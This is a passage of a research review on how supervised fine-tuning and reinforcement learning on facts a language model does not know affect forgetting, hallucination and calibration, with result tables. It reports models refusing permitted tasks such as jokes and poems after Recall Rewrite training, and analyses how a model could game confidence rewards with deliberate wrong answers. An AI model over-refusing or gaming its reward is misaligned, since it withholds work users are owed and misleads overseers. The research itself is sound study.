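Suppose an update raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1 point relative to Italy's, and the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7. Greece then also gains 0.7 points on Italy for Milan. If an identifier with an overlap of 0.1 replaced the name Bergadena, Greece would gain only 0.1 points. Neither update changes the answer for Milan if Italy was 5 points ahead. But thousands of invented places push Milan's scores toward various countries. These pushes partly cancel, but their combined effect still tends to grow with their number, as the distance from the start does in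 a random walk. Once any country's score passes Italy's, the model gives the wrong country for Milan.

In this account, the risk of forgetting rises with the learning rate and with the quantity

S = number of new facts × average squared overlap

It falls as the correct answer's initial lead grows. That fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown facts, where the lead is presumably small.

The account correctly predicts the order of the four conditions in the table, but it predicts the size of the effects poorly. If we use the measured similarities as the overlaps, a million identifiers give an S of about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000, and ten thousand invented names give about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to almost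 any text and has little to do with how the model stores places. The researchers present the account as qualitative.

### Two ways to protect old facts

If new facts damage old ones by overwriting parts of a shared memory, a developer could keep that memory from changing. Kaplan and colleagues tried this by updating only some parts of the network. The network's attention layers move information between tokens, while its feed-forward layers process each token's representation separately and seem to store many of the facts.

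The researchers also tried self-distillation, which lets all the weights change but penalises changes in the model's outputs. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy. They then trained on the full mixture with a loss that had two parts:

loss = error on the training answers + λ × divergence from the frozen copy's predictions

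The divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ (here 1) sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Part of the feed-forward layers ("gate" and "up") | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
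| LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

Freezing layers reduced forgetting only to the extent that it stopped the model from learning the new facts. It suits a developer who wants to teach a format or style and doesn't need the model to learn the facts in the data. It may be harder to apply to larger models. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, updating all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to a single component of the attention layers.

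Self-distillation is more useful because it let the model learn nearly all the new facts while losing only about 2 points from its peak. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. This makes sense if the harm comes from particular changes in the output, such as Greece becoming more likely relative to Italy, which a general limit on the weights doesn't target. In a further test with 10,000 invented places, preserving the copy's probabilities for its 76 most likely tokens at each position was enough to protect the old facts, but using 76 random tokens gave no protection.

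The researchers also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. A separate model wrote questions about those facts, and the researchers tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 229 held-out questions whose answers it knew well. With ordinary SFT, accuracy ended 7.4 points below the best level reached in any run. The gap was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points with attention-only training. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges response quality, ordinary SFT scored 50.5%, self-distillation 52.3% and attention-only training 47.2%, compared with 38.8% for the base model.

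The benefit in this test is less certain than in the controlled one. Each question counts for 0.4 points, and the model after ordinary SFT was only 2.6 points below where it had started. Its accuracy peaked at 86.9% after the third epoch and fell to 80.3% after the fourth, which gave the best responses. Stopping one epoch earlier would have preserved the facts but made the responses somewhat worse, so the main advantage of self-distillation here may be that the stopping point matters less.

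### Does the model stop using the name in the question?

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They measured the model's attention to a person's name just before it answered a question about that person. As they replaced more of the known facts with unknown ones, attention to the name and accuracy both fell. A model that gives the name too little weight has to rely on the rest of the question, which may indicate only that the answer is a university.

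Ghosal and colleagues had derived a similar effect mathematically for a simplified network. When the model barely knows a fact, training shifts attention from the subject toward the words that indicate the type of question. Those words occur in every question of that type, so the shifts add up and suppress facts the model has stored. Training on well-known facts shifts attention back to the subject.

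To test whether the lost attention to names causes the errors, Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the output of the attention layers. This greatly reduced the damage to known facts of the affected type. But the penalty restricts much of what the network can learn, so the result doesn't show that attention to names in particular is responsible. The penalty also lowered accuracy by 3.67% when the training data contained only known facts.

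In the freezing experiment, Kaplan and colleagues got the full damage by training the feed-forward layers alone, so changes to the attention layers are less likely to be the root cause. But the feed-forward layers feed into later attention layers, so training them could still divert attention indirectly. The loss of attention may be one effect of interference.

The way the damage spreads also suggests interference. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested them on variants of the same questions about known people. Scores fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether a birth year was even instead of odd, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. So overlap in question wording seems to matter as well as overlap in names.

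KnownPatch, a remedy for this damage, puts a small number of known facts at the end of training. The researchers trained a model on unknown facts and used known facts for the final 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. With 20%, accuracy on questions about invented people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and accuracy on real-world questions was slightly higher. Putting the known facts last worked better than shuffling the same data, even when only 5% of the facts were known.

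KnownPatch also helped with types of fact that were missing from the final batch, and none of the test facts were in it. The model can't have relearned those facts from the batch, so it must still have had many of them stored. At least some of what looks like forgetting is therefore a failure of recall, which a little practice on other facts can reverse. These tests cover the old facts, so a developer who also wants to keep the new ones would need to check how many survive the final stage.

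### Making up answers to unfamiliar questions

Forgetting can't explain a false answer to a question the model never knew how to answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of error in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that when a model has no stored knowledge connecting a training question to its answer, it can still reduce its average error by learning whatever response does best across all such questions. They called this a "blind guess" and expected the model to fall back on it whenever a new question was equally unfamiliar.

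They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. One version of the training data spread the correct answers evenly across the four letters, while in the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The best blind guess on those questions is to give B and C 50% each. This has an average loss of ln 2 (0.69), compared with ln 4 (1.39) for giving every letter 25%.

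Both models favoured the correct answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. If the correct letters in the test are evenly spread, the first model's guesses are roughly calibrated, while the second model is overconfident, putting 50% on answers that are right about 25% of the time.

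After training on the true answers to open-ended trivia questions, the model gave more false answers as questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar, instead of a false one. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random questions, the model declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

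Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3, so an answer with probability p of being right scored 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, on average. When declining also scored −3, guessing was always at least as good, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, guessing was better only if p was above 0.6, and the model learned to decline.

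Reward models also guess when they score unfamiliar answers. If the unfamiliar examples in their training data all have high scores, they give high scores to unfamiliar answers, including false ones. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training a reward model on answers from the same base model, whose attempts at unfamiliar questions were mostly wrong and so had low scores. They then used it to train a model to write biographies and plot summaries. The resulting model stated far fewer false facts than one trained with SFT, and at least as many true ones. When asked about the puppet series *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model made up a small yellow dog and its owner Jimmy, while the other model described it only as a series of short films with puppets.

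### Do the explanations conflict?

The interference and behavioural explanations mostly account for different errors. Interference is the better explanation when a model gets a known fact wrong after fine-tuning, because the damage depends heavily on how similar the new names are to the old ones. The behavioural explanation fits better when a model makes up an answer about something it never knew. It also fits Becker and colleagues' finding that models trained on unknown claims almost stopped declining to write biographies.

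Schulman's account needs some changes, however. In the trivia experiment, the models' behaviour varied with how familiar the question was, so they had not learned to answer regardless of what they knew. Made-up answers also have causes other than fine-tuning on unknown facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, small models trained from scratch on invented biographies began to make overconfident predictions about people they had never seen as soon as they learned facts about individuals. This happened during pre-training, and later fine-tuning damaged the facts the same models had stored.

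The two errors need different remedies. Self-distillation protects old facts, but the model still practises answering every question, so there is little reason to expect it to decline more often. Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" could help with both errors, since it gives the model a better response when it doesn't know the answer and removes the new facts that would interfere with old ones. Rewriting the answers to fit what the model knows could have much the same effect, but neither method teaches the model the new facts.

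Errors on uncertain items are harder to attribute to one cause. Training can easily disturb a partly known fact, as the losses on MaybeKnown facts show, but the question may also be unfamiliar enough to make the model guess blindly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions. To separate the two causes, researchers could repeat the experiment with invented places, then ask the models about real towns they had never known and allow them to decline. If training on identifiers left the old facts intact but still made the model guess about these towns, forgetting could not explain the guesses.

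## Does fitting the training answers to what the model knows reduce hallucination?

Real instruction data is harder to sort than single facts, because one answer usually mixes things the model knows with things it doesn't. The 3,467 crowd-written answers that Becker and colleagues used contained about 18 claims each. More than a third of the claims were opinions, context or simple reasoning that needed no stored knowledge. By their test, Qwen 3 4B knew 79% of the rest. Still, about two-thirds of the answers contained at least one claim it didn't know, so a developer who discarded those answers would lose most of the data.

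The alternative is to fit the training answers to what the model knows, which Becker and colleagues call knowledge-aligned SFT. The developer can have the base model write the answers, assuming it will mostly use facts it has, or can keep the human answers, estimate which claims the model knows, and cut the rest. In both cases the model still learns how to respond to requests, but it gets less training in stating things it doesn't know. That kind of training can disturb stored facts and encourage guessing.

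### Training on the model's own answers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) began *FLAME* with a pilot study that trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies. They measured accuracy with FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports. The base model scored 39.1% from memory and 55.4% with retrieved documents. Yet the model scored 35.7% after training on the more accurate, document-based biographies and 37.9% after training on those written from memory.

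That difference is small for a test using biographies of 183 people, but preference training produced a much larger difference. The score fell to 23.5% when DPO trained the model to prefer document-based biographies to its own, and rose to 41.6% when DPO trained it to prefer its own most accurate biographies to its least accurate ones.

The full method, FLAME, handles general instructions. A model first classifies each instruction by whether it calls for facts. For instructions that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, the human answer stays in the training data. For those that do, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, the base model is given five similar instructions with their human answers and generates ten answers to replace the human one. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the biography score from 44.7% under standard SFT to 49.5%. False claims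 per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while true claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. Scores on a general test of instruction following did not drop.

Becker and colleagues found no such benefit when they applied FLAME to Qwen 3 4B, probably because a model's own answers contain its errors. If the base model guesses a date in the history of coffee, FLAME trains the model on that date as if it were correct. A 70-billion-parameter model presumably makes fewer of these errors, which may explain why it gained more, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

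Evidence Rewrite, one of two new methods from Becker and colleagues, adds a fact-checking step. The base model drafts an answer and then expands it. GPT-4o mini splits the result into claims and compares each one with passages from Wikipedia. It then writes a new answer from the supported claims, or a refusal if too little remains. Even without the expansion step, this method clearly beat FLAME, so removing the errors does seem to matter.

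*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) extends the idea to reasoning. Its method removes wrong claims from biographies the model wrote, but in mathematics and code, where each step depends on earlier ones, it cuts everything from the first error onward and adds "Unsure from here". When a Llama 3 70B model was trained this way on biographies, mathematics, code and medicine, 87% of its statements and steps were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning, but its answers were only about half as complete.

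Developers already use some of these ideas. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes taking training answers from older versions of the same model, particularly where an answer should draw on the model's own knowledge. The developers also removed examples in which the model guessed at time-sensitive information instead of saying it didn't know.

### Cutting the claims the model does not know

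UNIT-cut, from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, starts from human answers and uses the model's token probabilities to estimate what it knows. At each token of a claim, it looks at the alternatives the model considered likely. A second model sorts these into ones that preserve the meaning, ones that contradict it and ones that change the subject. The score for the token is

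probability of the same meaning ÷ (probability of the same meaning + probability of a contradiction)

Suppose the claim is that someone was born in 1991. When it reaches the year, the model assigns 60% probability to 1991, 20% to other years and 20% to words that would begin a different kind of statement, such as a place. The year's score is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. UNIT-cut calculates the claim's uncertainty as 1 minus the product of all its token scores. It then removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims, and a language model joins the rest into a fluent answer.

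The threshold is relative, so the method would remove a quarter of the claims even if the model knew nearly everything. The method also suits only requests for information, because in a calculation, a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake can look certain.

Wu and colleagues tested UNIT-cut on a set of detailed human answers from seven fields. After three epochs, 70.5% of the claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies were true, compared with 50.2% after training on the uncut answers. The gain for Qwen2.5 14B was smaller, from 49.6% to 54.4%. The larger model may have known more of the original claims, leaving fewer to cut. A GPT-4o judge told to ignore truth rated both models' biographies as less informative after UNIT-cut.

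A developer can also select whole training examples instead of rewriting them. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, had a model answer each instruction several times. They ranked examples as more familiar if these answers agreed with one another and with the training answer. Ranking by familiarity alone made the model worse at following instructions, so they also ranked examples by quality. Training on the top 5% of Alpaca raised the biography score from 42.4% to 50.3% without any refusals. However, three selection methods that ignored familiarity reached about 48% with the same amount of data, so most of the gain probably came from the small, well-chosen set.

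Recall Rewrite, the other new method from Becker and colleagues, tests directly whether the base model can produce each claim. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the human answer into claims and marks those that need stored knowledge.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each marked claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
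5. The claim stays if at least two questions yield a supporting answer and at most two yield a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5 mini removes the other claims from the answer, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little remains.

For example, one human answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten of its answers, Qwen 3 4B gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The method therefore removed a true claim and left the rest of the human answer unchanged.

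The questions can also test the wrong detail. Another answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten sampled answers gave that year, but the questions also asked for the city, and three of them produced a wrong one. This exceeded the limit on contradictions, so the claim was removed. Processing the whole dataset cost about $44, which is cheap for 3,467 examples but would add up for the much larger datasets that developers normally use.

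### The comparison on Qwen 3 4B

Becker and colleagues trained the same base model on each version of the data and ran two tests on each resulting model. WildHalu covers 500 real people, places, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. In the other test, the models write biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. The supported share in the table leaves out refusals, and the approximate number of false claims is calculated from that share and the number of true claims.

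| Training answers | WildHalu: supported share | WildHalu: true / false claims | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported share | Biographies: true / false claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 76.6% | 8,059 / 2,500 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 / 9,000 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 / 2,900 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 / 9,800 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 8,111 / 1,900 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 / 6,100 | 3 |
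| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 / 1,900 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 / 5,000 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 / 1,200 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 / 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite gave the highest share of supported claims on both tests, but whether it is worth using depends on how much worse a false claim is than a missing true one. On biographies, it avoided about 7,000 false claims and lost 2,500 true ones. On WildHalu, it lost more true claims (1,900) than it avoided false ones (1,300). UNIT-cut removed fewer false claims but lost almost no true ones on either test, so it looks like the better choice for a developer who wants the model to keep answering.

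FActScore makes Recall Rewrite look much better than this. Becker and colleagues averaged the score over all requests and counted each refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. On biographies, Recall Rewrite scored 76.4%, compared with 34.1% for standard SFT. Its 252 refusals contributed 50.4 of those points, and the 248 biographies it wrote averaged about 52%.

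Even the supported share somewhat overstates the improvement, because the Recall Rewrite model skipped the people it knew least about. On the 248 people whom both models described, Recall Rewrite raised the supported share from about 49% under standard SFT to 56%. Only about 8 of the 20 points gained on biographies therefore came from describing the same people more accurately.

Most of the refusals on biographies were justified. The standard SFT model answered 248 of the 252 requests that Recall Rewrite refused, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. One was about Maja Jager, a Danish archer whom the standard model described as a Swedish singer. On WildHalu, some refusals were clearly mistaken. Recall Rewrite refused to describe the drug Lovenox, although the standard model made 21 claims about it, all correct.

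### How much of the gain comes from refusals?

The rewriting step put 302 refusals into the Recall Rewrite training data. When Becker and colleagues applied the same filter but included only 100 refusals, the model refused to write 66 biographies instead of 252, and its supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. That share is slightly below UNIT-cut's, and the model also made far fewer true claims than UNIT-cut.

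But refusal examples alone are not enough. In the earlier experiment, the models trained to imitate unknown claims were also trained on 302 refusals, yet they almost never refused to write a biography. Refusals seem to make a model more cautious only when its other training answers don't teach it to guess. Recall Rewrite therefore helps partly because it trains the model to abstain, which developers can also do directly.

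On new questions, this caution mostly made the model more willing to refuse, and only slightly better at telling when it should. UnknownBench mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about invented concepts. In one of its three parts, the standard model refused 51% of the unanswerable questions and 24% of the answerable ones. Recall Rewrite raised these figures to 79% and 47%. The share of correct decisions about whether to answer rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points in two parts of the benchmark and fell by 1.8 points in the other.

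Recall Rewrite also refused some tasks that needed no special knowledge. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, it refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for jokes, poems and similar writing. These refusals account for its entire 3.2-point loss on that test. They probably occurred because the rewriter had replaced some good answers in the training data with refusals, including seven from which the filter had removed nothing. Otherwise, general abilities changed little. Recall Rewrite averaged 68.9 over four tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions, compared with 69.8 for standard SFT.

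The main result also held for Olmo 3 7B, where Recall Rewrite raised the supported share from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies. The official Olmo model, after DPO and RLVR, reached 78.5% on WildHalu and 51.8% on biographies, and refused 229 biographies. Later stages of training can therefore produce similar caution, but Becker and colleagues did not test whether combining them with Recall Rewrite adds to the gains.

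The loss of detail may be avoidable too. The official instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 4B refused to write almost as many biographies as Recall Rewrite (243), but it made more than twice as many true claims in those it did write, and 60.5% of its claims were supported. Its training data and methods were different, so this is only a hint.

### Do the training answers have to be true?

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, compared training on true claims with training on claims the model treats as true. They used three chat models and three kinds of text: biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. Some training texts came from Wikipedia and others from the models.

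The researchers filtered the models' own claims in two ways. An external filter kept a claim if the matching Wikipedia article supported it. An internal filter used a probe of the model's activations to predict whether a claim was true. Every version of a text had the same number of claims. The table shows the percentage of supported claims when the trained models wrote new biographies.

| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
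|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's own text, random claims kept | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

The internal filter did better even though Wikipedia supported only 79–86% of the claims it kept, compared with all of the claims the external filter kept. It also did better on the other two kinds of text, except that Llama's results on plots were practically tied. Some of the advantage carried over to new subjects. After training only on plot summaries with the internal filter, Mistral scored 68.6% on biographies, although it refused 44.5% of the requests.

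These results suggest that a modest number of false claims in the training data does less harm than many unfamiliar ones, but they don't show that belief matters more than truth. The claims that only the internal filter kept were vaguer. For George Washington, they included that his mother remarried, while only the external filter kept his birth at Popes Creek Landing. A model that learns to make vague claims will be wrong less often without knowing any more. The probe was also trained on labels that the external checker had produced for other subjects, so it measures something closer to the model's ability to recognise truth than to its beliefs. On short trivia questions, the external filter did very slightly better.

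The internal filter can let a model's false beliefs into the training data, and a model that repeats them may be honest but still wrong. Recall Rewrite mostly keeps them out because it starts from human answers, but it can't make the model recognize them as false. One training question asked which song a line of lyrics came from. The base model answered U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, but the line is from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", so the training answer became a refusal. The refusal is correct because the model doesn't know the song. But as with other self-consistent errors, the model may have little information from which to learn when to refuse.

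Wu and colleagues measured this gap with UNIT-ref, a variant of UNIT-cut that keeps every claim and lists the uncertain ones at the end of the answer. They scored the lists by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of claims correctly flagged and the share correctly left unflagged, so chance is 50%. The lists scored 57–72% when compared with the trained models' own measured uncertainty, but only 50–55% at identifying which claims were false. Even flagging claims directly by their uncertainty score, with the best possible threshold, rarely scored above 65% at identifying false claims, because the models' uncertainty is low for some false claims and high for some true ones.

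## Does training on what a model already knows make it overconfident?

Removing unknown facts from SFT data tends to reduce false answers, but some always remain, so users also need to know which answers to doubt. Removing those facts seems to make the model's confidence a less reliable guide to this. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that training on known questions made models overconfident, while training on unknown ones improved their calibration.

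### Six mixtures of known and unknown questions

The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science. They sorted the questions with SliCK, counted only HighlyKnown questions as known, and left out the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown ones. They then built six training sets of equal size, with ratios of unknown to known questions ranging from 5:0 to 0:5. They measured confidence as the probability of the first token of the model's answer. They tested each model on OpenBookQA and on two datasets not used in training, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MathQA (mathematical word problems).

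Accuracy varied without a clear pattern, but calibration got worse on all three tests as the share of known questions rose. It was already worse when known questions made up a fifth of the data. The trend also appeared in three other models, in a medical dataset that the researchers had turned into open-ended questions, and when fine-tuning updated every weight.

When the model was trained on known questions, its accuracy levelled off by about step 200 while its confidence kept rising. When it was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. The model trained on known questions ended up with average confidence above 85% on both its right and wrong answers. At step 600, the AUROC for using confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.77 for this model and 0.85 for the one trained on unknown questions.

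The SFT loss helps explain this. For a one-token answer, the loss is −ln(probability of the right answer). If the model already gives the right option a 60% probability, further training can't improve its accuracy on that question, but raising the probability to 99% still cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.01. Training on known questions mostly raises the probability of answers the model already gets right. The model then gives one option nearly all the probability on new questions too, including those where its top option is wrong.

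### Limiting confidence only on known items

Deleting the known questions does not reliably fix overconfidence. When Wang and colleagues removed 25% of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. Deletion also raises the share of unknown items, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful in long training.

Their alternative, CogCalib, keeps all the data and changes the loss:

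loss = ordinary SFT loss + I × α × confidence penalty

I is 1 if the model already gives the training answer a high enough probability and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the penalty. One version of the penalty is label smoothing, which trains the model to give the right token a probability of about 90% instead of 100%. At intervals during training, CogCalib tests the model on a small separate set of questions and picks the threshold for I that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. "Known" therefore includes questions that the model has only just learned.

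With label smoothing, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 0.112 to 0.025, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell by an average of 57%. Applying the penalty to every question, or to a random selection of the same size, lowered accuracy, apparently because it interfered with learning the unknown answers.

CogCalib also kept the model better calibrated on new tasks than temperature scaling did. Temperature scaling is a common remedy that rescales all of a model's probabilities by one factor after training. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, and chose the factor using the same data, the ECE on OpenBookQA rose from 0.127 to 0.407.

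### Does this contradict the hallucination studies?

The studies mostly don't contradict each other, because they measured different outcomes. A well-calibrated model can still make many false statements, so training on unknown items could both improve calibration and increase hallucination.

The word "unknown" also means something different in a multiple-choice test. A model that guessed at random among four options would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in SliCK's 160 samples, since the chance of missing every time is 0.75^160, or about 1 in 10^20. A question therefore counts as Unknown only if the model almost always picks a wrong option. This means the unknown questions in OpenBookQA were mostly confident mistakes, like the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, and correcting hundreds of them understandably made the model less sure of itself. This can't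 be the whole explanation, because the open-ended medical questions showed the same trend.

The starting models differed too. Gekhman and colleagues used a base model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and preference training worsen their calibration. So an instruction-tuned model may start overconfident and have more to gain from being corrected.

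Training length may matter most. The learning curves from OpenBookQA cover 600 updates of two questions each, or 1,200 questions including any repeats. Gekhman and colleagues trained for far longer, and the damage they found appeared late in training. The benefit to calibration might disappear with training that long.

Some evidence suggests that training on what a model already knows would not make it overconfident. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on facts about invented authors, which the model could not have known. Ordinary SFT lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 13.9 points. They then made the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss, so that a batch with four times the loss got half the rate. With this change, the score fell by only 2.6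 points, the model learned the new facts about as well, and its calibration held up better than under ordinary SFT. This suggests that large updates on unfamiliar facts can harm calibration as well as accuracy.

The six mixtures contained only the two extremes and no uncertain items, so they don't show whether training on MaybeKnown facts, which gave Gekhman and colleagues the best accuracy, would also give good calibration.

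### How predictable is the effect of SFT on confidence?

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) gives a reason to doubt any simple rule. It tested 12 ways of computing confidence on six models and three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and mathematics), for a total of 216 combinations. It measured how well confidence ranked outputs by quality, which is closer to AUROC than to ECE. After SFT, the ranking got worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 statistically significant).

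After SFT, confidence scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident, while those based on agreement between samples tended to become underconfident. Confidence also depended on how closely an output resembled the training data, regardless of the output's quality. Before SFT, one model correctly answered yes when asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. After SFT, it wrongly answered no, with a score of 0.70.

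The study did not sort its training data by what the models knew, so it doesn't directly test the finding about known questions. But its results mean a developer can't safely predict calibration from the mix of training items alone. The developer has to measure it again after training, using the confidence score the finished system will use.

### A right-or-wrong reward ignores confidence

The usual RLVR reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 on average whether the model calls it a guess or a certainty, so this reward never penalises the model for overstating its confidence.

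Known items can't cause overconfidence in GRPO the way they do in SFT. A group of rollouts that are all correct provides no learning signal in GRPO, whereas SFT would keep raising the probability of the answer. GRPO's updates come from uncertain items, where training makes every correct rollout more likely, including lucky guesses.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 8B's average confidence on the 2024 AIME, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training. They argue that the model can maximize the correctness reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. Spreading the probability over several correct responses would score just as well, but the reward doesn't encourage this.

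Whether this makes calibration worse depends on the measure. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose and expected calibration error fell, both for token probabilities (from 0.311 to 0.248) and for the confidence the model stated in words (from 0.435 to 0.372). But when Ma and colleagues measured the gap only where confidence exceeded accuracy, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities and fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

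An experiment by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Binary Rewards* illustrates how a falling ECE can be misleading. They trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. They then tested the model on questions with both paragraphs present.

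With a correctness reward, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The Brier score was also 0.37, and the AUROC was 0.50. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer and got 37% of them wrong would get the same scores. The ECE fell because the model was right more often, but its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

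### Rewarding accurate confidence

To fix this, Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The average penalty is therefore

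p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the result doesn't depend on q, the model's stated confidence, and the second is zero only when q equals p, its true rate of success. The model therefore does best by stating p. If p is 30%, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states 30% and 0.57 when it states 90%.

A model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, but its reward would be zero. An honest attempt with q equal to p earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, which is 0.09 at a 30% success rate and increases with accuracy. With a logarithmic penalty, the same honest attempt would earn about −0.31, so the deliberate error would earn a higher reward. Using the absolute error, |q − c|, as the penalty would reward a model for rounding 70% up to certainty, because the average error is lowest at q = 1 whenever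 p is above one half.

The Brier penalty also restores a training signal in groups where every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong. Suppose four rollouts are all wrong, and three state 90% confidence while one states 50%. Their rewards are −0.81 and −0.25, with a mean of −0.67. Subtracting the mean gives −0.14 for each of the three and +0.42 for the fourth, so training makes the lower confidence more likely. In an all-correct group, training favours the highest confidence. Training on known and failed items can therefore adjust the model's confidence even when it doesn't help the model solve the problem. If all four rollouts state 90%, their rewards are equal and the signal disappears.

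GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation, which hides how large the differences between rewards are. In the example, the advantages become −0.58 and +1.73, and they would be the same if the fourth rollout had stated 89% instead of 50%. Damani and colleagues left out the division for this sort of reason. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) found a similar problem in a method that gives the model a confidence target and penalises errors more heavily when the target is higher. After the division, the heavier penalty usually made no difference to the advantages, and the model stayed insensitive to the target.

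### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tests

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between a correctness reward and RLCR. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence on tests similar to the training data and on other tests.

| Study, model and training data | Similar tests: before RL | Correctness reward | RLCR | Other tests: before RL | Correctness reward | RLCR |
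|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
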